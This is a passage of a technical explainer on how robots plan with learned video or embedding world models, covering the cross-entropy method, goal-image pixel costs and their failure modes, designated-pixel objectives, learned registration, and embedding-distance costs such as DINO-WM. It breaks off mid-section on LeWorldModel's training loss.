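# Goal images and learned distance functions as objectives for robots that plan with visual prediction

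## How a robot plans with visual prediction, and where the goal enters

Visual planning controls a robot by predicting what its camera will show. The robot takes a picture of the scene, and a neural network predicts what would follow from many sequences of movements. The robot then carries out the beginning of the sequence whose predicted result best matches a goal. The goal is often a goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look when the task is done. Researchers have applied the method mostly to robot arms that push, grasp and place objects on a table, and to simulated agents that navigate mazes.

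The network that makes the predictions is called a predictive model, or usually a world model in recent papers. It takes the current observation and a sequence of actions, such as "move the gripper 3 cm left, then close it", and predicts what comes next. Early systems predict images, while many newer ones predict embeddings. An embedding, or latent, is a list of numbers that another network, the encoder, produces from an image. Predicting embeddings saves the computation needed to generate every pixel of every imagined future.

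### Training without a task

For *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), Finn and Levine placed a bin of 10 to 20 objects in front of each of ten robot arms and recorded 50,000 attempted pushes as the arms moved to randomly chosen positions. Nobody set the arms a task or labelled the recordings. A network learned to predict the next camera frames from the previous frames and the commanded movements, and its only training signal was the difference between predicted and recorded pixels.

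Later systems keep this principle. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which adds an action-conditioned predictor to a large video encoder, used under 62 hours of robot video, all of a remotely operated arm. It used no information about rewards, which task the operator was attempting, or whether the attempt succeeded.

### One round of planning

Once the model exists, someone supplies a goal and the planner has to find actions that lead to it. Write o for the current observation, f for the predictive model, g for the goal and a₁, …, aₙ for a sequence of n actions. The general problem is then:

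minimise C( f(o, a₁, …, aₙ), g ) over all sequences a₁, …, aₙ

C is the planning cost, a single number that should be low when the predicted outcome matches the goal. Systems differ in which predicted steps they count. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) adds up the cost of all ten predicted frames, whereas the planner in *V-JEPA 2* uses a terminal cost, computed only on the last predicted step. The choice matters when the robot must first move away from the goal to get around an obstacle, because a summed cost penalizes every step of the detour, while a terminal cost depends only on where the predicted sequence ends.

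Since f is a large neural network, no formula gives the best sequence, so the planner has to search for it. It usually uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), a general optimisation technique from the late 1990s. In a made-up example, a cup has to move 8 cm to the right, the gripper already touches it, and the model predicts that the cup will move exactly as far as the gripper. The planner only has to choose the length of the push.

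1. It draws 200 push lengths from a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10 cm. About half of them go the wrong way.
2. It runs the model on all 200 and computes the cost of each predicted outcome.
3. It keeps the 10 cheapest, which will lie roughly between 7 and 9 cm.
4. It fits a new bell curve to those 10, with a mean near 8 cm and a standard deviation of about half a centimetre.
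5. It draws 200 fresh lengths from the new curve and repeats the procedure. The 10 cheapest now lie within about half a millimetre of 8 cm.

Real plans contain many more numbers. One action of the arm in *V-JEPA 2* has seven (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper), and the planner fits a bell curve to each of them at every step of the plan. The size of the search varies a lot. Finn and Levine drew 40 sequences, kept 10 and ran four rounds for the first plan, then used one round of 20 sequences for each later plan so that the robot could replan about every 200 milliseconds. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws 300 and keeps 30, for 10 or 30 rounds depending on the task. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses 50 sequences and 30 rounds, and looks 5 to 25 steps ahead.

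This prediction takes time. The *V-JEPA 2* planner needed 16 seconds to choose one action. Cosmos, a video-generation model that the same researchers adapted for comparison, needed four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples per round. At that rate, picking up an object and putting it down takes over an hour.

The robot then executes only the first action, or first few actions, of the winning plan, takes a new picture and plans again. This is called model-predictive control (MPC). It limits prediction errors, which accumulate as the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, because each new plan starts from a picture of the actual scene. It also lets the robot recover from surprises. In one trial described in *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper partway through the task, and the robot grasped it again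 and carried it to the goal.

Ebert and colleagues found that a robot that replans could alternate indefinitely between planning a push and planning a grasp. They fixed this by starting each search from the previous plan. Another problem is that the planner scores the end of a long plan, but the robot executes only the beginning before replanning. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, scored the end of the executed part instead, which restored performance on two standard simulated tasks.

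### Where the goal enters

The planner gets all its information about the task through C and g. Ebert and colleagues used one video model with several kinds of objective. A user could mark a pixel on an object and the place where it should end up, or add a goal image to make the positioning more precise. For looser goals, such as "the fork is to the right of the plate", the user supplied a few pictures of success. The system used these to build a success classifier, a network that outputs the probability that an image shows the task completed. Planners that predict embeddings usually encode the goal image as a list of numbers and minimise the embedding distance, which is the distance between that list and the one for the predicted outcome.

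Task success means that the intended change in the world happened, and researchers measure it independently of the planning cost. In the pushing experiments of Ebert and colleagues, a person marked where the objects had come to rest, and a push counted as successful if the object lay within about 7.5 cm of its target. Tian and colleagues determined success from the simulator's record of the scene. The search has access to neither measurement. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that in the embedding planners, CEM ranks candidates only by their distance to the goal embedding. A run can therefore end with a low cost and the cup in the wrong place, without the planner detecting the error.

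Published success rates also tend to be measured on goals the robot can reach. Tian and colleagues took their goal images from trajectories that the simulated robot had executed, so every goal was reachable in the time allowed. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) draws its goal images from held-out demonstrations for the same reason. In a kitchen or a warehouse, someone would have to produce the goal image, typically by demonstrating the task once or having another system generate the image, and the robot might be unable to reproduce exactly what it shows.

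### Predictor, cost and search

A trial can fail because of the predictor, the cost or the search. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) formalizes the same division as a fixed world model, a terminal cost and a rule for updating the planner's current candidates. *VIScore*, a diagnostic tool for these models, treats the encoder as a further component and also considers the task's tolerance, since a flaw that ruins a precise placement may not matter for a rough one.

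Finn and Levine's robot failed to rotate an empty bottle because its prediction model got the bottle's mass wrong. The robot pushed too close to the centre, so the bottle slid along with the arm instead of turning.

It is often harder to tell whether the prediction or the cost caused a failure, and Zeng and colleagues show one way to do so. They took failed runs of LeWorldModel, a compact model that plans with embeddings, on a simulated cube-moving task. They then restored the simulator to the moment of decision and executed a candidate plan that the planner had rejected. In one run, the chosen plan had left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, while the rejected candidate brought it to 1.49 cm and succeeded. When they encoded pictures of the two real outcomes and computed their costs, the failure scored 207 and the success 345. Because this comparison used no predictions, even a perfect predictor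 would have led to the same mistake. In another run, the cost ranked the real outcomes correctly, at 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the better one, but the model had wrongly predicted costs of 2.87 and 55.00, so the error was in the prediction. Zeng and colleagues caution that such replays show where the inconsistency appears but do not isolate a unique internal cause.

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a planner three times on the same 50 simulated maze tasks, with the same model and cost but different random starting actions. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, yet 46 of the 50 were solved in at least one run. The model and cost were evidently good enough for most of the tasks, but a typical search missed solutions that another search found. Three further runs that started with five times as many low-level candidates did no better, averaging 70%.

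The same experiments show why the division is not always clear. This planner improves its actions by following the gradient of the cost in small steps instead of resampling. Over 720 decision points, the first ten steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was still about 23, although the model's predicted error had kept falling. The longer search was mostly finding actions whose error the model underestimated. A stronger search can thus turn a tolerable fault in the predictor into a failed plan, and blaming only the predictor or only the search would be somewhat arbitrary.

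Another way to find the source of failures is to replace one part of the system and keep the others fixed. Tian and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, so any remaining failures had to come from the cost function or the search. They also kept one learned model and changed the search. In early trials on simulated pushing, a version of the cross-entropy method (CEM) with added gradient steps succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for a standard gradient-based optimiser.

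*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) changed only the cost. Success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 cases in a simulated two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a small maze, which is strong evidence that the original cost had been the bottleneck there. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) reports that mean success across four simulated tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8% with the predictor frozen, but this improvement is harder to interpret because the objective, the search and the starting proposals all changed together.

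### One predictor for any objective

The predictor is trained without a goal, so it can in principle serve any objective supplied afterwards. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) credits the clearest statement of this design to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who proposed in 2022 that a world model should predict possible futures, a separate cost module should evaluate each one, and a planner should act on the one rated best. *DINO-WM*, an influential embedding planner, explicitly requires the model to be independent of any particular task. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, describe training a model on recorded trajectories and then planning new tasks with it as a popular recent approach. Mylonas and Spyropoulos contrast this approach with systems that learn a reward predictor, a value function or a policy,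 which are tied to one objective and may need to be adapted for a new goal.

In these robots, the predictor models which actions lead to which outcomes, and a separate cost function specifies the goal. An operator can therefore change the goal without changing the predictor. But a better predictor doesn't protect against a badly specified goal, because it makes the planner better at reaching whatever outcomes the cost function favours.

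The practical results support the claim within limits. Ebert and colleagues used a single model for 16 tasks, ten of pushing and grasping and six of folding cloth. With it, the robot brought the marked point to within 15 pixels of its target in 75% of trials, while a hand-written controller did so in 18.75%. A model trained only on towels could also predict how a pair of shorts would fold. The predictor in *V-JEPA 2* ran with identical weights on arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the researchers kept the model unchanged and gave the planner three goal images in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place.

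However, even when a predictor is trained without goals, the way its data are collected partly determines which goals it can serve. Ebert and colleagues found that arms moving at random rarely lift anything. A model trained on such data would predict lifting imprecisely, and the planner would be unlikely to find a lift in its search. They therefore added a reflex that closed the gripper whenever it came near the table, after which about 20% of the recordings with rigid objects included some sort of grasp.

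The planner also needs a goal. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, call prediction "only half of planning". The other half is a cost function, and in the embedding planners deployed so far, someone has usually written it by hand after training. A person might want the cup on the shelf with nothing spilled, but the model outputs a predicted image or embedding, and neither has a separate entry for the cup, the shelf or the spill. The person has to express the goal as a function of pixels or embedding numbers, because the planner can evaluate a future only in those terms.

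Some goals are hard to specify with camera images. One camera view cannot fix a position in three-dimensional space, so Ebert and colleagues used two cameras for lifting tasks. Their system could not handle goals that hide the object, such as putting something in a box and closing it. A goal image can also specify too much, because it records the position of the arm, the shadows and every object in the background, whether or not the person cares about them. Pixel comparisons, embedding distances and success classifiers are different ways to convert the person's goal into something the planner can compute, but each leaves out part of the goal or adds requirements the person did not intend.

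## Comparing the prediction with a goal image pixel by pixel

The simplest planning cost is the sum of squared differences between the predicted image and the goal image at every pixel. It works with any predictive model that outputs images and needs no extra training. Some of its weaknesses come from comparing the images pixel by pixel, and others from the goal image itself.

### What a goal image fixes and what it leaves out

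Suppose someone wants a robot to move a mug to the left side of a table, and makes the goal image by putting the mug there by hand and taking a photograph. If a spoon in the photograph has since moved, the robot would also have to put the spoon back to match the image perfectly.

The robot's arm causes the most trouble. If it is missing from the goal image, a perfect match requires it to leave the camera's view. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Know Thyself* that planners which compare pixels usually need a goal image showing the robot in a plausible final pose. Such images are cumbersome to collect, and they tie the goal to one particular robot. Some earlier systems kept the arm out of every image instead, but it then had to enter the scene, act and withdraw at each step. This made the systems extremely slow and ruled out tasks that need dynamic motion.

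A single photograph also loses depth. Each pixel records the light arriving along one line of sight, so an object held 10 cm above the table can appear at the same pixel as an object lying on the table farther from the camera. The second camera that Ebert and colleagues used for lifting tasks resolves this ambiguity because it views the scene from a different angle, and only one point in space lies on both lines of sight. In a simulated task where an arm had to place a block on a raised platform, Hu and colleagues found that adding a second view raised success from 8 to 14 of 20 trials.

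A photograph also doesn't show what lies inside or underneath something else. In *VisuoSpatial Foresight for Multi-Step, Multi-Task Fabric Manipulation*, Hoque, Seita and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to fold two opposite corners of a cloth over each other in a set order. The underside of the cloth was a single colour, so it was hard to tell from a colour image which corner was on top. They added a depth image, which records how far each point is from the camera.

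Finally, many goals allow more than one final scene. A towel can cover a spoon with any pattern of wrinkles, and a cup can stand in front of a plate wherever the plate is. If the goal image shows one acceptable arrangement, a pixel-by-pixel comparison penalizes all the others.

### How squared pixel error goes wrong

Write x̂ₚ for the brightness of pixel p in the predicted image and gₚ for its brightness in the goal image. The squared pixel error is:

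C = sum over all pixels p of ( x̂ₚ − gₚ )²

For colour images, the sum includes the same term for each colour channel. Some papers take the square root of the total, which does not change how the planner ranks single images.

In an invented example, a robot arm covers 400 pixels of the image and an object covers 30. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and both differ from the plain background by 0.5, so each mismatched pixel adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the cost. The goal image shows the object on its target and the arm in some final pose.

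One plan brings the arm to exactly that pose but never touches the object. The 30 pixels where the object should be and the 30 where it still is are wrong, so the total error is 60 × 0.25 = 15. Another plan puts the object exactly on its target but leaves the arm somewhere else. This makes 800 pixels wrong, so the total error is 800 × 0.25 = 200. The planner therefore chooses the first plan, even though it doesn't move the object.

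If the arm is a bar 10 pixels wide and 40 long, shifting it sideways by one pixel uncovers 40 pixels and covers another 40, which adds 20 to the error. This is more than the error from leaving the object where it is, so the planner will leave the object unmoved rather than end with the arm one pixel out of place.

Pixel error also stops reflecting distance once the object and its target no longer overlap, and this would be true even if the arm were invisible. Suppose the object is 6 pixels wide and 5 high, and lies to one side of its target. The cost rises by 2.5 for each of the first 6 pixels of offset, as the overlap shrinks. It reaches 15 when the overlap is gone, and is still 15 at 10 pixels and at 40. A push that brings the object from 40 pixels away to 10 therefore has the same cost as doing nothing, so the cost gives no basis for choosing it.

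Some bad outcomes score better than progress toward the goal. If the robot knocks the object off the table, only the 30 empty pixels at the target are wrong, and the cost falls to 7.5. Blurry predictions can also score well. If the object's landing position is uncertain, the model may smear the object faintly over 120 pixels, none of them on the target. The cost is then about 9.4, which is lower than for a sharp prediction of the object 10 pixels from its target.

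Ebert and colleagues describe the first of these problems as a common failure, in which the planner matches the arm to its position in the goal image and disregards smaller objects. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, plotted the planning cost along a trajectory planned with pixel distance and saw the same behaviour, with the arm moving to match the example image instead of doing the task.

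Hu and colleagues ran the cleanest test, in which the planner used the simulator itself as a perfect predictor. In each of 100 tasks, a simulated arm had five actions to push one of three objects to a spot 10 cm away, and success meant that the object ended within 1 cm of that spot. The goal images showed no robot. With pixel error, the arm succeeded 16% of the time, because the search tended to select actions that moved the arm out of the picture. When the goal image has no arm, an arm anywhere in view can add more error than placing the object correctly removes. In the invented example, the arm adds 100 and correct placement removes only 15.

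Hu and colleagues then removed the arm from the comparison. A robot knows its own joint angles, and its manufacturer supplies its shape, so with a calibrated camera a program can compute which pixels the arm covers. Their cost ignores those pixels:

C = λ · (distance of the gripper from its goal position) + (pixel error outside the arm)

For pushing, they set λ to zero, so the position of the arm no longer mattered. Success in the same simulated test rose to 95%. On a real arm whose data the model had never seen, the planner succeeded in 22 of 30 pushes with the masked cost and in none with plain pixel error, using the same predictor for both. With plain pixel error, the arm tended to retract towards its base. The masked cost also worked with five goal images that showed a human arm in place of the robot's, while plain pixel error failed on all five.

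Plain pixel error did better on the simulated robot that had supplied the training data, where a standard model using it completed 86 of 100 pushes, against 92 for the masked system. The gripper started behind the block, which only had to end within 5 cm of its target, so a rough forward push may often have been enough.

Masking the arm requires a calibrated camera and leaves shadows and bystander objects in the comparison. It also lets the planner reduce the error by hiding an object behind the gripper, where the object adds no error at its current position. Hu and colleagues did not see this happen in practice, because their search was strong enough to find the true solution, which has even lower error. For picking up and placing, they had to bring the gripper term back and supply three goals in turn. With the gripper term alone, the planner ignored the block.

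### Marking a pixel and its destination

The early visual planners specified goals with individual pixels instead of comparing whole images. In Finn and Levine's 2016 system, the user clicks on a pixel of the object, called a designated pixel, and then on the place where it should go. This requires no goal image, and the arm, the shadows and the rest of the scene do not affect the objective.

This works because their video model builds each predicted frame mostly by moving pixels of the previous one, so it has to estimate where every pixel goes. The planner can apply the same estimated movements to a map of probabilities, which starts at 1 on the designated pixel and 0 everywhere else. After each predicted step, the map shows where the marked point on the object is likely to be. The model learns these movements from its ordinary training on video, without motion labels.

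Finn and Levine chose the actions that gave the designated pixel the highest probability of landing on its target. This objective was adequate for short pushes, but, much like pixel error, it is nearly flat when the target is far away. The probability of reaching the target within the planned steps is then close to zero for every candidate, so the planner has little basis for choosing among them.

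Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, replaced the probability of arrival with the expected distance to the target. If Pₜ(d) is the predicted probability that the marked point is at position d after t steps, and g is the target, the cost is:

C = sum over steps t of [ sum over positions d of Pₜ(d) · ‖d − g‖ ]

If the model gives a 70% chance that the point ends up 10 pixels from the target and a 30% chance that it ends up 20 pixels away, the cost of that step is the expected distance, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 pixels. Pushing the object from 40 pixels away to 30 now lowers the cost, even though the object cannot reach the target within the plan.

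Both costs were tested with the same predictor on 20 pushing tasks. For objects the robot had handled in training, the older cost left the marked point an average of 25.9 pixels from its target in images 64 pixels wide, compared with 29.4 for random actions. Using the expected distance as the cost reduced the average to 9.2 pixels. For new objects, it reduced the average from 24.6 to 17.5 pixels. The results varied a lot between tasks, but the improvement for familiar objects is large and came from the cost function alone.

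Designated pixels avoid over-specifying the goal, but they can under-specify it. One marked point does not determine which way the object faces, so a user who cares about orientation has to mark at least two. The robot is also free to disturb anything unmarked. To keep another object in place, the user marks it and gives its current position as its target. The planner then usually found a path around that object. Without the mark, it did not steer one object around another when it needed to, which Ebert and colleagues attribute to the model's uncertainty when several objects collide.

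### Keeping track of the marked object

A designated pixel is useful only while the system can track it. The arm often passes in front of objects, and the early video model then lost track of them because it drew the arm over the object in its predicted image and stored nothing about what was behind. The probability for the pixel's location then moved with the arm, so the planner wrongly predicted that a stationary object would travel with the gripper. The 2017 study identified this as one of the major causes of failed plans.

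The remedy was to let the model copy pixels from the first image of the sequence, which is a real photograph:

next image = M₀ · (first image) + sum over i of Mᵢ · (previous image, moved in the i-th way)

The masks M are weights that the network computes for each pixel. When the arm moves away from an object it was hiding, the model can restore the object from the first image, assuming the object stayed still. Ebert and colleagues tested this on tasks in which the robot had to push one object around another without moving the second. With new objects, the older model brought the pushed object 0.8 pixels closer to its target on average, and the new model brought it 10.6 pixels closer. Both models moved the obstacle by only about a pixel.

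That handles occlusion within one plan, but a robot that replans after every action also has to find the object again in each new camera image. The 2017 system used the model's predicted position as the object's new position. Nothing corrected the errors, so over a long push the marked point could drift off the object and onto the table, and the planner would then try to move that patch of table instead of the object.

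In the 2018 system, Ebert and colleagues added a second network that performs registration, which means finding which points in two images correspond. Given the current image and the first image, it outputs a map of displacements. The displacement at the pixel the user originally marked gives the object's present position. If the user has also supplied a goal image with the object's target point marked in it, the network matches the current image to that one too. This produces two estimates:

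position from the start image = d₀ + F₀(d₀)

position from the goal image = d_g + F_g(d_g)

Here d₀ and d_g are the points the user marked in the start and goal images, and F₀ and F_g are the displacement maps. The system takes the median displacement over a small neighbourhood of each point to make the estimates steadier. It uses the maps only in these neighbourhoods, so clutter elsewhere in the image has no direct effect on the cost.

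The registration network is trained on the same unlabelled recordings as the predictor. It takes two frames from one recording and shifts the pixels of each to reproduce the other, and training reduces the remaining colour difference. Another loss term discourages abrupt jumps in the displacements. The frames are one step apart at the start of training and eight steps apart by the end, so the network learns easy matches before hard ones.

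Matching becomes less reliable when the object is in very different places in the two images. Early in a push, the start image is usually the better reference, and near the end the goal image is. The system therefore weights the two by how well the colours agree. If eᵢ is the colour difference between the marked point in reference image i and the point that the network matched to it, the weight is:

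λᵢ = (1/eᵢ) / (sum over j of 1/eⱼ)

The planning cost is the sum of λᵢ · cᵢ, where cᵢ is the expected-distance cost computed from estimate i. In a made-up example, errors of 0.30 for the start image and 0.05 for the goal image give weights of 0.14 and 0.86. If the two estimates give costs of 12 and 4, the combined cost is about 5.1, close to the cost from the more heavily weighted estimate. With two cameras, the same formula also weights the estimates from each view.

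Ebert and colleagues note that if several objects have the same colour, the network could point to the wrong one and still receive a high weight because the colours match.

They tested registration on 15 short pushes and 20 long ones, with the gripper disabled so that the robot had to push.

| How the system located the object | 15 cm pushes | 30 cm pushes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's own forecasts | 83% | 20% |
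| A standard tracker from the OpenCV software library | 83% | 45% |
| Learned registration | 83% | 66% |

On the short pushes, the tracking method made no difference. With a tolerance of 7.5 cm, moving the object halfway was enough to succeed. On the long pushes, the robot had to cover at least three quarters of the distance, and relying on forecasts failed most of the time. The gap between forecasts and registration is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between registration and the standard tracker is less certain because it amounts to about four pushes out of 20. Still, registration needed no labelled data, whereas Ebert and colleagues describe the tracker as hand-designed and supervised.

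These repairs change what the user has to provide. The simplest version needs only two clicks, but a goal image requires someone to arrange the scene, photograph it and mark the object in the photo. To specify a position in three dimensions, the user has to mark it in both camera views. The goal also has to be a specific place, so less specific goals still need the success classifier.

### Where plain pixel error is enough

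Plain pixel error can work well when the object of interest fills much of the image and already overlaps its target, as fabric on a table often does. Hoque and colleagues trained a video model entirely in simulation, on about 7,000 sequences of random pulls at a square cloth seen from directly above. Each action grasped a point on the cloth, lifted it, pulled and let go, and the next image showed the cloth after it had settled. Even the most crumpled starting positions covered about 41% of the area the smooth cloth would occupy, so the cloth overlapped its goal from the start.

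The planner minimised the pixel distance between the last predicted image and the goal image, over three colour channels and one depth channel. With a picture of a smooth cloth as the goal, the simulated robot averaged 89% to 93% coverage, depending on how crumpled the cloth was at first. A system trained to imitate an expert smoother averaged 89% to 94%. The planner reached its coverage without an explicit objective to maximise it, but it needed more actions than the imitation system.

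The same model could fold the cloth when the researchers changed the goal image. For a single diagonal fold, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with both colour and depth, 10 with colour alone, and none with depth alone. Pixel error also agreed well with human judgement in this task. Hoque and colleagues judged the final states by eye, and their boundary between success and failure corresponded to a pixel distance of roughly 2,500.

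A double fold, with three layers in the middle, succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, and seven of the eight had the layers in the right order. Many failures happened because the model predicted that the robot had caught a corner of the cloth when its grasp had narrowly missed.

The researchers also tried four single folds on a real surgical robot. The robot generally pulled the cloth in the right direction but never produced a clean two-layer fold. When they replayed the same actions in the simulator, the cloth folded reasonably well. Planning with this objective had therefore produced sensible actions, and the failures came from differences between simulated and real cloth and from the robot's imprecise grasping.

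Pixel error can also suit clean simulations of rigid objects. Tian and colleagues used it alone for pushing cubes, a cylinder and a sphere around a simulated table. Two video models trained to minimise squared error reached 65% and 80% success. Planning with the simulator as a perfect predictor did significantly better than planning with learned models, so many of the remaining failures came from prediction errors.

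That seems to contradict the 16% that Hu and colleagues measured with a perfect predictor. The difference probably lies in the goal images. Tian and colleagues took theirs from executed pushes, so the images showed the arm where a successful push would leave it. A robot moving its arm to that position will often push the object along with it. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the goal image had no arm, and matching it drew the robot away from the task. Pixel error may thus work in a benchmark partly because the goal image shows where the arm should end up, which a person's photograph of a tidy table would not.

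For a simulated desk with buttons, a drawer, a sliding door and blocks, Tian and colleagues found that planning improved when they added a success classifier for each task to the pixel error. Their final objective was half the pixel error plus ten times a term from the classifier.

### Pixel error alongside a vision-language model

Newer systems still use pixel error as one part of a larger objective. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a video predictor with a vision-language model, a general network that takes images and text and produces text. When the user supplies a goal image, the planner sums the pixel distances between that image and every predicted frame.

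They consider pixel error effective for tasks with only one stage, such as pushing a button, but it misleads the planner when the robot has to fetch something first. If the task is to take an object from A to B, the planner usually sends the arm directly to B without the object. Both weaknesses of pixel error probably contribute, since moving the arm towards its final pose lowers the cost at once, while picking up the object doesn't lower it until the object begins to overlap its place in the goal image. Because the cost is summed over the predicted frames, it also penalizes the detour to pick up the object.

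Chen and colleagues therefore ask the vision-language model to name the next thing the robot should reach and any objects it should avoid. A tracker follows these through the predicted frames, and a second cost is computed from the distances in the image:

C_VLM = sum over frames of [ (distance from gripper to next object) − (distance from gripper to obstacle) ]

At each step, the vision-language model also selects a weight w of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the planner minimises w · C_pixel + (1 − w) · C_VLM.

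They tried each cost alone and then the full system on a real arm, with the objects in random positions.

| Task | Pixel error only | Vision-language cost only | Both, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a towel | 27% | 57% | 77% |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 0% | 47% | 60% |
| Turn on a lamp | 60% | 57% | 83% |
| Wipe up water with a towel | 0% | 10% | 37% |

When planning with pixel error alone, the robot never completed the banana or wiping tasks, both of which require it to fetch something before it can use or place it. On the lamp task, which requires no fetching, pixel error did about as well as the vision-language cost. Combining the two costs worked better than using either alone on every task, so the pixel comparison still added useful detail. Chen and colleagues found that the vision-language model sometimes located the wrong object, which would explain why its cost was not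 enough by itself.

With one obstacle, the vision-language cost also fails to penalize a gripper that overshoots the next object while moving directly away from the obstacle. The cost reaches its minimum at the object and stays at that value along the straight line beyond it. On the wiping task, where the robot has to avoid a bottle, even the full system failed in almost two thirds of the trials.

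## Measuring distance to the goal in a learned embedding

Most recent visual planners compare embeddings instead of pixels. With an encoder E and a predictor P, they compute the planning cost C as follows:

z_g = E(goal image)

ẑ₀ = E(current image), and ẑₜ = P(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ) for each action aₜ

C = ‖ẑₙ − z_g‖²

This cost has the same form as squared pixel error, but it compares embedding values instead of brightness values. Ideally, the encoder gives a small block as much weight as a large arm, and gives shadows little weight. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this cost assumes that, of two scenes, the one whose embedding is closer to the goal's embedding is also closer to the goal.

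A planner can compare an outcome's embedding with the goal's using the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up squared differences, the L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences, or the cosine distance, which compares only the embeddings' directions. These can rank outcomes differently. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and one outcome differs from the goal by 3 and 0 while another differs by 2 and 2. The second is closer by squared Euclidean distance (8 versus 9), but the first is closer by L1 distance (3 versus 4). *DINO-WM* and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) use the squared Euclidean distance, while *V-JEPA 2* uses L1. Terver and colleagues list cosine similarity as an option but tested only the other two.

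A goal image can specify too much, and embeddings don't solve this. In Push-T, a standard simulated test, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block. The version in *DINO-WM* counts a success only if both the block and the pusher match the goal image, so the test rewards the planner for copying the pusher's position too.

### Encoders that learn by reconstructing images

The oldest approach is the autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image, a second network called a decoder rebuilds it, and training reduces the pixel error of the rebuilt image. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a bell curve instead of a single point, and a penalty pulls these curves towards one standard curve. This encourages neighbouring points to decode into similar images.

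Embed to Control, a 2015 method, combined reconstruction with a constraint on how the embedding changes. As Terver and colleagues describe it, the change must be approximately linear around any given state, which lets a classical control algorithm compute the actions. The method needs no reward signal. Deep spatial autoencoders, from the same period, produce the image coordinates of a set of feature points, so distance to the goal is roughly how far those points are from their goal positions in the image.

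An encoder trained by reconstruction should keep whatever helps the decoder lower its pixel error, so it should favour large objects, as the pixel cost does. In the earlier invented example, leaving out a 30-pixel object adds 7.5 to the error, while drawing the arm one pixel out of place adds 20. An encoder with little capacity would therefore get a lower error by dropping the object than by misplacing the arm.

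Two experiments, both on the Push-T task, suggest that training with a reconstruction loss can hurt planning. When Maes and colleagues added this loss to their model, success fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that it makes the encoder store visual details that do not matter for control. A similar change to *DINO-WM* reduced success from 92% to 80%, although its encoder was frozen and the loss affected only the predictor.

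### Frozen general-purpose features

*DINO-WM* uses DINOv2 as its encoder, a network that other researchers had trained on more than 100 million images, and leaves it unchanged. The encoder divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each patch, about 75,000 in total. Only the predictor learns from the robot's data, by minimising the squared error in its prediction of the next embedding. General-purpose features should keep the shapes and positions of most visible things, including those irrelevant to the task. The distance to the goal adds up the differences over all patches, so an object that covers few patches can still have little influence on it.

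The training data were simulated: 2,000 random trajectories for a maze, 1,920 for two rooms separated by a wall, 3,000 for a two-joint arm that has to match a pose (Reacher), and 18,500 noisy replays of expert demonstrations for Push-T. The researchers tested 50 pairs of start and goal images per task. They also tried other frozen encoders and two models that learn by reconstructing images, DreamerV3 and IRIS. DreamerV3 and IRIS normally also learn from rewards, but they had none here.

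| Encoder or model | Maze | Wall | Reacher | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, one vector per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, from videos of people handling objects | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, from labelled photographs | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |

DreamerV3 did slightly better than the DINOv2 patches on the two navigation tasks, so an embedding learned by reconstruction can be good enough when the scene is simple. The patches did much better on Reacher and Push-T. The two DINOv2 rows are especially useful to compare because both embeddings come from the same network. *DINO-WM* attributes the single vector's worse results to spatial detail lost when one vector has to summarise the whole image.

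Success on Push-T rose with more training data, from 8% with 200 trajectories to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with all 18,500. With block shapes absent from training, the planner succeeded only 34% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of inferring how a new shape will move. The large embedding also makes planning slow. One search with 100 candidates and 10 rounds took 53 seconds.

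### Training the encoder and predictor together

An encoder trained together with the predictor can specialise in the robot's own scenes. It should keep whatever helps to predict the next embedding and drop unpredictable detail. However, the easiest way to make the next embedding predictable is to give every image the same embedding. The prediction error is then zero, and so is every distance to the goal. Researchers call this collapse, and each method needs a way to prevent it.

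PLDM, the system from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), adds six terms to the prediction loss. According to Maes and colleagues, the main ones require each number in the embedding to vary across images, discourage different numbers from carrying the same information, and keep the embeddings of consecutive images close together. Another trains a small network to recover the action from two consecutive embeddings. When Maes and colleagues searched for the best weights on Push-T, they found that two of the six were zero, including the weight for recovering the action.

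LeWorldModel needs only one extra term:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · (departure of the embeddings from a standard bell curve)

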